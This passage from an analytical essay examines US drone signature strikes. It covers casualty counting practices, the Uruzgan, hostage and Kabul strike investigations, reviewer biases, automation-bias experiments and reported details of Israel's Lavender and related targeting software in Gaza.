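Some of the disagreement is over words, since the khassadars were police and the Associated Press did not simply call them civilians. The American official may also have described the video accurately. Landay pointed out in *Obama's drone war kills 'others,' not just al Qaida leaders* (2013) that militants and ordinary tribesmen in that region dress alike, and that carrying a weapon is an old Pashtun custom. A jirga with four Taliban guests could well look like a Taliban meeting from the air. That would explain why the CIA attacked these men, but it isn't evidence that they were militants.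 More than a year later, US officials still insisted that all of them were.

### What the government recorded

The CIA records that Engel and Windrem reviewed cover 114 strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan from September 2010 to October 2011. They list about 600 dead, only one of them as a civilian, whom NBC's sources identified as the wife or girlfriend of an al-Qaeda leader. The CIA listed no men as civilians. It described those killed in 26 of the strikes, about a quarter of all the dead, only as "other militants", and those killed in four more as "foreign fighters".

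Landay had reviewed similar records for the newspaper group McClatchy two months earlier. He found that at least 265 of up to 482 people killed in the year to September 2011 were not senior al-Qaeda leaders. The CIA had assessed them as Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists. Of 95 strikes, 43 hit groups other than al-Qaeda, such as the Haqqani network, an Afghan insurgent group allied with the Taliban. These records also listed one civilian death. Zenko thought NBC had used some of the same documents, so the two investigations don't independently confirm each other.

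The administration had said that it authorised drone strikes only against senior operational leaders plotting imminent attacks on Americans. The 265 deaths that Landay reported show that the real policy was much broader, but they don't show that those people were civilians. The other 217 people killed were certainly not all senior leaders, since news reports counted only six top al-Qaeda leaders among the year's dead.

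The records also contradict what the government said at the time. In June 2011 John Brennan said that for nearly a year there "hasn't been a single collateral death". Woods and Serle (2013) pointed out that US intelligence officials knew of at least one civilian killed that year, on 22 April according to Landay.

The government later gave a higher figure in the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*, which covers January 2009 to December 2015 and excludes Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. According to the summary, 473 strikes killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants, so non-combatants made up between 2% and 5% of the dead. The government acknowledged in the same document that non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths for the period ranged from more than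 200 to slightly more than 900.

The government offers several reasons why its estimates differ from others. It says it has secret intelligence about who belonged to an armed group, such as whether a man gave orders within it, and that it combines video, intercepted communications and informants' reports from before and after a strike. It also says that terrorist groups spread false stories in the local press, which some of the other estimates rely on.

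These reasons are plausible in general, since a man's neighbours may not know that he is a fighter, or may not say so. But the evidence available after a strike was often poor. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law found little sign that American investigators visited the sites or interviewed anyone there. Officials said they watched the aftermath and the funerals on video and intercepted calls and emails about the dead, but phone signals in the area were weak and few homes had the internet. The explosions often left bodies unrecognisable.

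The official figures are also hard to test, because the government did not break them down by country, year or strike. Columbia's minimum for Pakistan in 2011 alone is 72 civilians, which is more than the government's minimum of 64 for all the countries and all seven years in its count. The 38 civilians and police killed at Datta Khel would make up a third of the government's maximum, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it ever stopped counting them as militants.

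Even with complete figures, the government and the Bureau might be counting different things. The government's definition of "non-combatants" leaves out members of enemy forces, people taking a direct part in the fighting, and anyone else it could target in "national self-defense". Someone who supplied food to militants might therefore be a civilian in the Bureau's count and a combatant in the government's, even if both agreed on what he had done.

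### Enemies by default

In *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (2012), Becker and Shane revealed a counting rule that would explain much of the gap. According to ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*, the administration in effect counted "all military-age males in a strike zone" as enemy fighters. It reclassified a man only if explicit intelligence proved his innocence after his death. Some CIA officials disliked the rule. One called it "guilt by association" and complained that "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are", according to The Intercept's *Media Outlets Continue to Describe Unknown Drone Victims as Militants* (2014). Zenko, who skimmed NBC's documents, thought their count of one civilian death was plausible only under this rule.

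The Director of National Intelligence denied that the government treated every military-age male near a target as a combatant. According to the summary, the non-combatant figures include people whom there was too little evidence to call combatants, which would be the reverse of the reported rule. The summary also mentions that the review process had changed over time, so both accounts could be true of different years. But there is other evidence that the dead were presumed to be combatants in the years when strikes in Pakistan were most frequent. Officials told Engel and Windrem that the CIA counted a dead person as a combatant unless a preponderance of evidence later showed that he was a civilian. That standard required less than explicit proof of innocence, but under it unknown men still counted as enemies. The military's EKIA label worked in much the same way, according to the leaker quoted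 earlier.

Besides lowering the civilian total, this default hides a signature's mistakes from the people who use it. To find out that a pattern picks out the wrong people, an agency has to compare the people it struck with what it later learned about them. Let p be the share of the dead who really were fighters, and c the share of the innocent dead whom later evidence clears. If everyone else counts as a fighter, then:

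recorded precision = 1 − c(1 − p)

Suppose later evidence clears 5% of the innocent dead. A signature that is right 90% of the time will be recorded as right 99.5% of the time, and one that is right only half the time will be recorded as right 97.5% of the time. Both figures look excellent, so a manager comparing them would have little reason to drop the second signature. If investigators could clear 80% of the innocent dead, the recorded figures would be 92% and 60%, and the second signature would be obviously worse.

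In Pakistan, the CIA probably identified closer to 1% than to 5% of the civilians it killed. By Columbia's minimum figures, about one in six of the people killed in 2011 was a civilian. If that share also held for the 600 people in the NBC documents, about 100 of them were civilians, and the CIA identified one. The periods don't match exactly and Columbia's count has its own problems, but even if the count is several times too high, the CIA would have missed nearly all of its errors.

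The check is also circular. Being a man of fighting age among suspected militants helped mark someone as a target, and was also enough to count him as an enemy once he was dead. An analyst could then cite the enemies killed in earlier strikes as evidence that the pattern worked. No published document shows that the CIA refined its signatures this way, but it could not have refined them properly with records like these.

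Some mistakes are easier to find when the target has a name. Landay reports that on 18 February 2010, CIA operators were watching a funeral in search of Badruddin Haqqani, the second-in-command of the Haqqani network. They picked out a man whom the mourners greeted with deference, followed his car and destroyed it, killing Badruddin's younger brother Mohammad. The CIA discovered its mistake and later killed Badruddin, but it did not record Mohammad as a civilian. The intelligence report called him an active member of the network, while friends told reporters that he was a religious student who had nothing to do with terrorism.

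### Operation Haymaker

Having a named target doesn't help much if nobody finds out who else died. Operation Haymaker was a US special operations campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and early 2013. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* cites the source who leaked the campaign's records as saying that each mission aimed to kill or capture a specific person. Its airstrikes were therefore personality strikes. US forces also had informants in the area, which they often lacked in Yemen and Somalia.

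During five months of 2012, Haymaker's 27 airstrikes killed 155 people whom the military labelled EKIA (enemy killed in action). Only 19 of the dead were "jackpots", the military's word for the intended targets. A table in the records gives the airstrikes a success rate of 70%, apparently by dividing the 19 jackpots by the 27 strikes. Jackpots made up about 12% of the dead if the 155 include them, and about 11% if they don't. The table doesn't make clear which is the case.

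The 70% is the share of airstrikes that killed their target. A strike counts as a success whether it kills only the target or ten other people as well. This measure also makes airstrikes look better than ground raids. Haymaker's 27 raids caught or killed 13 of their targets, a success rate of 48%, but they killed only two people and captured 61. Interrogators could find out who the prisoners were, which was much harder with the dead.

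The 12% is also easy to misread. ProPublica's *What You Need to Know About the Latest Drone Revelations* points out that the other people killed were not necessarily innocent, and that it isn't clear who they were. A Taliban commander's companions are often fighters. If the 155 include the jackpots, there were 136 others, and the share of the dead who were not fighters could be anywhere from zero to nearly nine in ten. The EKIA label doesn't narrow that range, because the military applied it to unknown men by default. The leaker thought that the dead were more likely to be groups of men or teenage boys, killed because intelligence suggested that the target might be among them.

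In November 2012 a drone killed a man believed to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. In its summary of the strike, the task force listed one enemy killed in action while it was still waiting for confirmation that the man was Munib.

Some evidence suggests that drone strikes in Afghanistan were more likely to kill civilians than strikes by manned aircraft. Larry Lewis, a former researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, studied civilian casualties there for the US military and found that drone strikes were ten times more likely to kill civilians. Much of his work was classified. He blamed the narrow view from the drone's camera and the scattered network of people behind each strike. Dennis Blair, however, had defended drones to Engel and Windrem by arguing that an attacker knows better whom he is killing with a drone than when he calls in artillery or an airstrike.

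Lewis had studied the incidents in detail, so his finding deserves more weight than a general assurance. But outsiders can't check it, and drones and manned aircraft may have flown different kinds of mission. It also compares types of aircraft, not ways of choosing targets, so it is weak evidence about signature strikes. Troops in Afghanistan were required to investigate suspected civilian casualties immediately, as Grut and Shah note. That rule probably revealed civilian deaths that would still have been counted as enemy deaths in Pakistan.

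### Which deaths came from signature strikes?

No public dataset cleanly separates signature strikes from personality strikes. Press counts sort the dead into militants and civilians, and the government's totals combine every kind of strike. Estimates of how common signature strikes were also differ. Heller put them at the vast majority of US drone attacks, but a former senior intelligence official told Engel and Windrem that they made up as many as half of the drone attacks in Pakistan at the height of the campaign in 2009 and 2010.

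The closest thing to a list of signature strikes is the 26 strikes on "other militants" in the NBC documents, but it is a poor substitute because the label describes what the CIA knew about the dead, not how it chose them. The CIA might have recorded an unknown man killed in a signature strike on a Haqqani compound as a Haqqani fighter. A missile aimed at a named man might miss him and kill strangers, whom the agency could list as "other militants". Landay could say only that some people died in what appeared to be signature strikes. In some of these, the CIA had watched a vehicle visit the site of an earlier drone attack, then destroyed the vehicle a few days later.

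We therefore can't calculate what share of the people killed in signature strikes were civilians, or tell whether that share was higher than in personality strikes. Datta Khel shows how badly a signature strike can go wrong, but one strike can't show how often that happens. Half a dozen current and former officials told Engel and Windrem that signature strikes generally kill combatants. They may be right, but if they were relying on the CIA's casualty records, those records counted most unknown men as combatants by default.

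The government could probably at least identify which strikes were signature strikes. A former official told NBC that Datta Khel was one, so people inside the government presumably know which others were too. They could publish that list without naming any targets.

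## Why did human reviewers let wrong identifications through?

Outsiders can rarely find out what the people approving a strike saw or how they interpreted it. Two exceptions are the attack on a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010 and the drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, both of which the US military admitted were mistakes. Investigators questioned those involved, and parts of the files later became public. For a third strike, which killed the hostages Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto in January 2015, most of the public account comes from the White House.

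In Uruzgan and Kabul, the people watching decided early that they had found the enemy, then took ordinary behaviour as proof. In both cases somebody else noticed children before the attack, but the warning reached the people in charge in a weakened form or not at all. Before the 2015 strike, as far as is publicly known, nobody noticed anything wrong.

Only the 2015 strike was strictly a signature strike, because it was a planned attack on a compound with no named target. The attack on the Uruzgan convoy also targeted strangers because of their behaviour, but nearby soldiers called it in as self-defence. In Kabul the military was looking for a particular car and hit the wrong one, which is closer to a personality strike on the wrong man. None of the public accounts mentions a software score, so all three strikes are evidence about people applying rules of thumb.

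### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, helicopters landed 12 US Special Forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan police and troops at the village of Khod, where they had to wait for daylight to search for a bomb factory. While they waited, they heard a stream of Taliban radio messages calling for reinforcements, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), an essay based on the military's investigation file. Just before five o'clock, the crew of a gunship overhead found vehicles with their headlights on, five or six kilometres away.

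The soldiers' air controller, who spoke to the aircraft on behalf of the ground commander, replied at once that "those vehicles are bad". Nine minutes later he thought the rules of engagement would allow an attack, on grounds of hostile intent and "tactical maneuvering". All he knew about the vehicles' movements was that they were heading roughly towards Khod. The gunship's commander could see warm shapes but couldn't tell men from women or children, so he asked the crew of a Predator drone to take a closer look. As soon as the Predator's pilot saw one of the vehicles on his screen, he reported "definite tactical movement". He later told the investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, that he meant the people were not moving in the random way he would expect of "normal civilians".

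The drone crew in Nevada then looked for weapons. The pilot first told McHale that they had seen long, cylindrical objects about 200 times. He then put the number of weapons at about 30, and finally conceded that the video analysts had definitely identified one or perhaps two. McHale himself counted three sightings in more than three and a half hours, possibly all of the same weapon. That is very few for a convoy supposedly on its way to a battle, in a country where ordinary men own rifles.

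The video analysts, known as screeners, were watching the same pictures in Florida. At 5:36 they reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes the crew's reaction. The sensor operator, who aimed the camera, swore and said he didn't think children would be out at that hour. The pilot wanted to know why the screeners hadn't said "possible child", and why they were so quick to call children but not rifles. He passed the report on to the air controller as "two possible children". Three minutes later the crew thought they saw men throw somebody into the back of a truck. Without asking the screeners, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields", which made even people who didn't look like fighters count as evidence of an attack.

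Claims about the threat became more definite as they were passed on from the people watching the video. Also at 5:36, the soldiers' headquarters logged a positive identification of 43 to 55 people "in two groups carrying weapons". The ground commander asked for helicopters in case a fight broke out. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it described troops already in contact with the enemy, and the crews took off expecting trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban.

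One check worked for a while. At 5:14 the gunship's crew was ready to fire, but the ground commander held back, and at 5:22 the controller admitted that "the current rules of engagement don't fit". The vehicles were nearly eight kilometres away and nobody had confirmed a weapon. McHale later praised the commander's patience. But the commander's doubts were about whether the rules allowed an attack yet, and he kept planning to attack the convoy once it came closer.

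*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reports that the drone crew watched the three vehicles for more than four hours before helicopters attacked. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 wounded, although the Los Angeles Times (2011) later reported at least 15 dead. After the attack, the drone crew saw women and children by the wreckage, and one crew member said, "Screener said there weren't any women earlier" (transcript reproduced by the blog Dead Wild Roses, 2015).

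McHale concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" any information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts for not giving the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were harmless. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), General Stanley McChrystal reprimanded four officers and gave two others milder admonishments.

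### The hostages in the compound

Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the 2015 strike than for Uruzgan, where the crew can seem careless. Officials in 2015 worked under a much stricter standard and seem to have followed it.

The target was an al-Qaeda compound in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015* (2015), Earnest confirmed that officials had targeted the compound itself rather than any named person. They had to be nearly certain that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound and that the strike would harm no civilians. They had watched it for hundreds of hours, almost continuously in the last few days before the strike. Earnest said officials also look for credible intelligence that contradicts their view, and a "red team" of analysts from outside the case tries to find flaws in it.

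Officials had correctly identified the compound from the pattern of activity there, but the pattern did not establish who else was inside. The strike killed Ahmed Faruq, an American who had become a leader of al-Qaeda's branch in the Indian subcontinent. It also killed two hostages, Weinstein, an American whom al-Qaeda had held since 2011, and Lo Porto, an Italian held since 2012. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary*, officials had "no reason to believe either hostage was present".

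Officials based the second judgement, that no civilians were there, at least partly on not having seen any. PBS reported that Obama cited hundreds of hours of surveillance to explain why they had believed it. Yet Earnest also told reporters that al-Qaeda goes to "tremendous lengths" to conceal hostages. If so, not seeing a hostage is very weak evidence that none is there.

Let h be the chance, before any surveillance, that a compound of this kind holds a hostage, and s the chance that surveillance would reveal a hostage who was there. If analysts see nothing, then:

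chance that a hostage is present = h(1 − s) ÷ (1 − hs)

Suppose h, the chance before surveillance that a hostage is present, is 2%. If surveillance would reveal a hostage 95% of the time, seeing no hostage reduces the chance to about 0.1%. If it would reveal one only 5% of the time, the chance is still 1.9%, so the analysts have learned almost nothing.

Longer surveillance helps only if each hour brings a new chance to spot someone, as people assume it does. To use invented figures, a 1% chance every hour would give a 95% chance of at least one sighting in 300 hours. But if the guards never let a man leave a back room, a drone's camera will miss him for all 300 hours. In general, a standard of "near certainty" is only as reliable as the surveillance's ability to find evidence that would disprove the identification.

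The government missed the mistake in its assessment right after the strike. In February, according to the public radio station WRVO (2015), intelligence officials picked up talk that the two men were dead, then went back through drone video and intercepted communications. They reached a confident conclusion only in April. Earnest said there was no evidence that anyone had departed from the procedures, and announced an internal review and an inspector general's inquiry.

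This account deserves some caution because the White House had an obvious interest in stressing how careful everyone had been, and the public has no transcript of what the analysts or the red team said to each other. Somebody may have raised the possibility of hostages. But if the account is accurate, a demanding procedure with plenty of time still failed, because it had no good way to detect hidden hostages.

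### The white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops and more than 100 Afghans during the US evacuation. At a briefing, General Kenneth McKenzie described what the strike team knew on 29 August (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In 36 hours, the team had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of them conflicting. One recurring detail was a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six drones were watching a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when a white Corolla pulled up there at 8:52 a.m.

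McKenzie said, "We selected this car based on its movement" at a known area of interest. The strike team followed it for eight hours. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for an American aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that Ahmadi spent the day picking up his employer's laptop, driving colleagues around and filling containers with water to take home. The supposed ISIS-K safe house where he picked up the laptop was his boss's home.

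Ahmadi arrived at the aid group's office at 9:35. According to the NZ Herald, the commanders did not know what the building was. Late that morning, while Ahmadi and two others unloaded bags and jugs there, the team received a report that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The timing was a coincidence, but it must have looked like strong confirmation.

Just before 5 p.m., the car backed into a walled courtyard a short drive from the airport. One of the people involved told investigators that by then new intelligence indicated the attack would not come until the next day, but the team was afraid of losing the car. The missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

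No public account records any doubt within the strike team before the launch, although the video gave reason for it. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the video and found a child visible two minutes before the strike, though he told Stars and Stripes (2021) that this was "100% not obvious" to people who weren't looking for it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Said also told the *New York Times* that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before the launch. CIA drone operators who were also watching saw children, but they worked elsewhere and their warning didn't reach the strike team in time.

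Within 20 minutes of the strike, people on the strike team knew that the video showed possible civilian casualties. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes a witness in the file who learned about 25 minutes after the strike that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard". Within three hours, analysts who went through the video frame by frame had counted three dead children. Central Command still said in a public statement later that day that it had "no indications" of civilian deaths. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the *New York Times* published its own investigation.

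Said interviewed 29 people under oath. The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) reports his conclusions that confirmation bias and communication breakdowns had combined with "execution errors", and that nobody had broken the law. Janes quotes him as saying that the central mistake was linking the intelligence to "that house, and that car". The intelligence itself may have been good, since the day after the strike somebody fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound. In December, Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the decision to hold nobody accountable.

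### How a match survived so many reviewers

All three groups started with a question about people and ended up answering an easier one. The rules in Uruzgan required "positive identification" of a legitimate target, which most of those involved wrongly took to mean finding enough weapons. At 5:26 the air controller told the aircraft's crew that "we are trying to work on justification". From then on, finding a rifle would have been enough, even though a rifle does not distinguish a Taliban fighter from a farmer. Holder (2022) uses the incident to argue that legal compliance alone does not protect civilians well enough. In Kabul the team compared the car's movements with ISIS-K's known habits, but identifying the building where it stopped at 9:35 would have told them far more about the driver. In 2015 officials established whose compound it was.

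Once the question is whether something matches, nearly anything can count in favour. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. The files from Uruzgan and Kabul contain a remarkable number of examples:

| What people saw | How they read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan: travellers stopped at dawn to pray | Taliban preparing something "nefarious" | The usual morning prayer |
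| Uruzgan: men kept watch when the vehicles stopped | A Taliban commander's bodyguards | Probably nervous travellers in Taliban country |
| Uruzgan: a warm spot in the back of a truck | "All their guns" | Never established |
| Kabul: men loaded packages with care | Explosives | Probably water containers |
| Kabul: the car made many stops on an "erratic route" | An attempt to avoid cameras | A working day of lifts and errands |
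| Kabul: a man in the courtyard approached the car | An accomplice | The driver's cousin, a former US military contractor |
| Kabul: a large fireball followed the missile | A bomb in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

Any of these could have been a sign of an attack, but they were weak evidence because innocent people do the same things about as often. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a flag counts as evidence, is close to 1 for a man carrying a bag. If innocent drivers produce five such observations as often as attackers do, the odds of guilt shouldn't change, but analysts who treat each observation as twice as likely to come from an attacker will multiply those odds by 32.

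This is why eight hours of watching did not help. McKenzie cited the eight hours as proof that "this was not a rushed strike", while Said blamed the compressed timeline. Both have a point, because the team had little time to learn the driver's normal routine but plenty of time to collect things that seemed to fit. By McKenzie's account, it followed nobody else as closely. If it had watched a second white Corolla for those hours, it would probably have seen bags, detours and closing gates there too. Just Security pointed out that the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan.

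Having many people in a position to catch these mistakes may have made them more likely. In diffusion of responsibility, each person does less because others seem to be responsible. The Uruzgan file shows how this happened. The ground commander chose not to carry a video receiver because he knew that analysts with large screens were watching the drone's pictures. The headquarters commander later said the picture there was "scratchy", so staff relied on text messages from the drone crew and the screeners. The drone crew didn't know that the ground commander had no video. They briefly discussed what the children meant for the legality of an attack, but decided that this was the ground commander's problem. The helicopter crews responded to what they understood to be an emergency, and an Air Force general said airmen are "not in the business of determining" whether such an emergency is real.

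The officer running the headquarters that night had been in the post for three weeks. The three officers senior to him were asleep, and he saw no reason to wake them. "I just monitored and saw what happened," he told McHale.

The screeners had the best information but the least power to stop the attack. They typed their observations into a chat room, and the pilot then decided how to word them for the forces on the ground. The chief screener was a civilian contractor who outranked the junior Air Force officer beside her, according to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, and McHale was surprised to learn that someone so central was not in the military. The screeners in Florida had no veto like the one in the rules for JSOC's operations in Yemen and Somalia, where a single objection from an ambassador or a CIA station chief was enough to stop a strike.

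In the other two cases, as in the 2015 mistake, people treated not seeing civilians as evidence that there were none. In Kabul, the team believed the courtyard was clear, although high walls surrounded it. In Uruzgan, the Predator's camera showed only the lead pickup and part of the second vehicle most of the time. The men were in the pickup and the women and children were in the other two vehicles, so the screeners' failure to report women was weak evidence that none were there. When the crew couldn't see guns either, the pilot said that Afghans hide them under their clothes. By that reasoning, the men were fighters whether or not a rifle was visible, because not seeing one meant they were hiding it from drones. The military used much the same logic when it habitually counted unidentified dead men as enemies until evidence cleared them.

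### What experiments show about advice from machines

In these three strikes, people mostly trusted other people. When the first identification comes from software, the corresponding worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) summarises decades of research as suggesting that people who monitor an automated system lose some awareness of the situation and find it harder to step in.

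The experiment closest to a targeting decision is Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulation that left them uncertain, participants decided whether images showed enemies or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. They reversed their decisions in most of the cases where it disagreed, and became substantially less accurate. It made no difference whether the robot was physically in the room or on a screen, and participants trusted a more humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

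Because the advice was random, this design separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the evidence, which no investigation of a real strike can do. But the participants knew that nobody would die, and they had no career or comrades at stake. They also had little reason to trust their own first judgement of an unclear image, so deferring to the machine was reasonable if they believed it was competent. A trained analyst who has watched a road for hours might be harder to sway, or might be so invested in the first identification that he performs worse.

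Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) suggests that people's willingness to overrule a machine depends partly on their experience of AI. In an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on a targeting system could make its users more trusting without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The participants were members of the general public, so the effect of military training still needs to be tested.

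The strikes suggest that people are more likely to stop an attack when the reason for holding off is hard to dispute and they have the authority to refuse. The ground commander in Uruzgan held off his attack for as long as the obstacle was a distance in kilometres, which nobody could dispute. The crew could dispute the screeners' warning about children because it depended on an interpretation of blurry video. The commander could also refuse to fire, while the screeners couldn't. Extra time helped much less than one might expect. The reviewers in Kabul had eight hours, compared with the 20 seconds reported for some reviews of software-generated targets in Gaza, and still let a wrong identification through.

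Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and found that support for military AI fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People evidently see a human decision as a safeguard, but in a task like Holbrook's, where the person was more accurate before hearing the machine's advice, that advice weakened the safeguard.

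### Would it have happened without a pattern?

Soldiers made mistakes like these long before the word "signature" was in use. The Press Herald describes a drone strike that killed two Americans during a firefight. The crew saw muzzle flashes and quickly took the shooters for the enemy, without a pattern of life or a list of suspicious behaviours. An analyst in Indiana noticed that the shooters were firing away from the Marines under attack, but the strike went ahead. Misread behaviour can also lead to the wrong person being killed in a hunt for a named man. The CIA killed Mohammad Haqqani after its operators mistook him for his brother at a funeral.

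Some failures can be explained by reviewers ignoring the rules rather than by the psychology of how they interpret video. The New York Times reported that Talon Anvil, a secret strike cell that ran much of the air war against Islamic State in Syria, frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians.

The objection is largely right. Confirmation bias and diffusion of responsibility do not require a classifier, or even a signature, and the three strikes can't show that targeting by pattern causes more of these mistakes than targeting by name. All three are also known disasters, so they leave out the times human review worked. When someone calls off a strike because a screener saw a child, there is no investigation file, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often review succeeds.

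The Uruzgan strike offers one fairly clean comparison. At 5:34, the screeners reported a possible weapon, and the pilot passed it on without complaint. Two minutes later, the screeners reported a child, and the crew swore, demanded a review and added the word "possible". Both reports came from the same team, watching the same video. The obvious difference is that the weapon report fitted what the crew already believed. This is good evidence that the earlier identification changed how the crew treated new reports. The poor picture alone can't explain the difference, since it should have made the crew equally doubtful about the weapon.

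This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of classifying people by pattern, because a crew hunting a named commander might have behaved the same way. Researchers could test the effect directly by showing three groups of trained analysts the same surveillance video. Beforehand, they would tell one group that the people in it matched a fighter profile, tell another that a named suspect was among them, and tell the third nothing. Comparing how many children each group reported would show whether the profile made any difference.

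A named suspect has a face, a voice and a history, and reviewers can find that any of these doesn't match. For the Uruzgan convoy, the crew had only an idea of how normal civilians move. The travellers prayed, showed almost no weapons and had children with them, and the crew treated all of this as evidence against them. Geographical Imaginations asks what the travellers could have done differently to avoid the attack, and it is hard to think of anything.

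## What changed when software drew up the target lists?

During the first weeks of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers approved the bombing of men whom software had scored as likely fighters. The officers had each man's name and could listen to his voice, but some used the voice only to confirm that he was male. These officers said that nobody required them to check why the software had scored him as a likely fighter. The Israeli military denies that this was its policy.

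These were personality strikes by the definitions used here, because the targets were identified by name. But many people were on the list because their phones, contacts and habits resembled those of known fighters, which is the kind of evidence used for signature strikes.

### How Lavender marked people

Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. The Guardian also reported their accounts, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared them with the newspaper, so the two articles are not independent sources.

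The army already had a category called "human targets", people it could bomb at home with civilians around them. It had reserved the category for senior commanders, and an officer who proposed one had to cross-check the evidence against the commander, find his house and establish when he was in it. After Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. But it had never routinely tracked the junior members and didn't know who they were.

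According to the officers, the army turned to Lavender, software that learned the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, describes a very similar machine. The book's examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People familiar with Lavender gave The Washington Post much the same list in 2024.

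War makes the last two features much less informative. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, cites a UN count of 1.7 million displaced people in Gaza. One of the officers said Palestinians change phones all the time in war. Unless the army corrected for this, some civilians' scores would have risen just because they were fleeing the bombing.

In a 2023 lecture, the officer in charge of data science at Unit 8200 described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains software on known members and many people of unknown status, but no confirmed civilians. The NSA's analysts had done something similar when they assumed that the users of 100,000 random Pakistani phones were innocent.

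The "known members" were not all fighters either. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He expected the software to pick out more civilians as a result. Other officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a militant's old phone.

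The number of people Lavender marked depended on the threshold. A senior officer, whom the article calls B, said the list held 37,000 names at its peak. He said that on days when his unit ran out of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were shouting for more.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then approved the use of Lavender's lists without further checks of the evidence. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, in addition to any bystanders harmed. Lavender's precision was still far better than SKYNET's, mainly because fighters made up a much larger share of the population, roughly one in 50 residents.

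The real number of mistakes was probably higher. If the checkers were measuring affiliation with Hamas, a policeman could count as a correct match. They also measured the error rate before some of the changes in the threshold. To use invented figures, suppose the original threshold marked 25,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and a lower one added 12,000, 40% of them wrongly. Then 7,300 of the 37,000 would be mistakes, or about 20%, though officers would still be quoting 10%.

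B. also said that the army's most common mistake was bombing a son, a brother or a stranger to whom the target had given his phone. Checking whether a sample of the names belonged on the list would not reveal this mistake.

### From a name to a house

The army also had to locate the people on the list before it could bomb them. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, including tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants. According to +972 Magazine, former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that it produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting in 2021, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year. The Washington Post describes the Gospel slightly differently, as an umbrella system that also draws on the estimates of other algorithms.

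"Where's Daddy?" tracked the phones of people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have entered his family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. It also warned that a phone's location is too imprecise, and too weakly tied to one person, to justify a strike by itself. Officers told +972 that the army bombed junior suspects at home, usually at night, because they were easiest to find there. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

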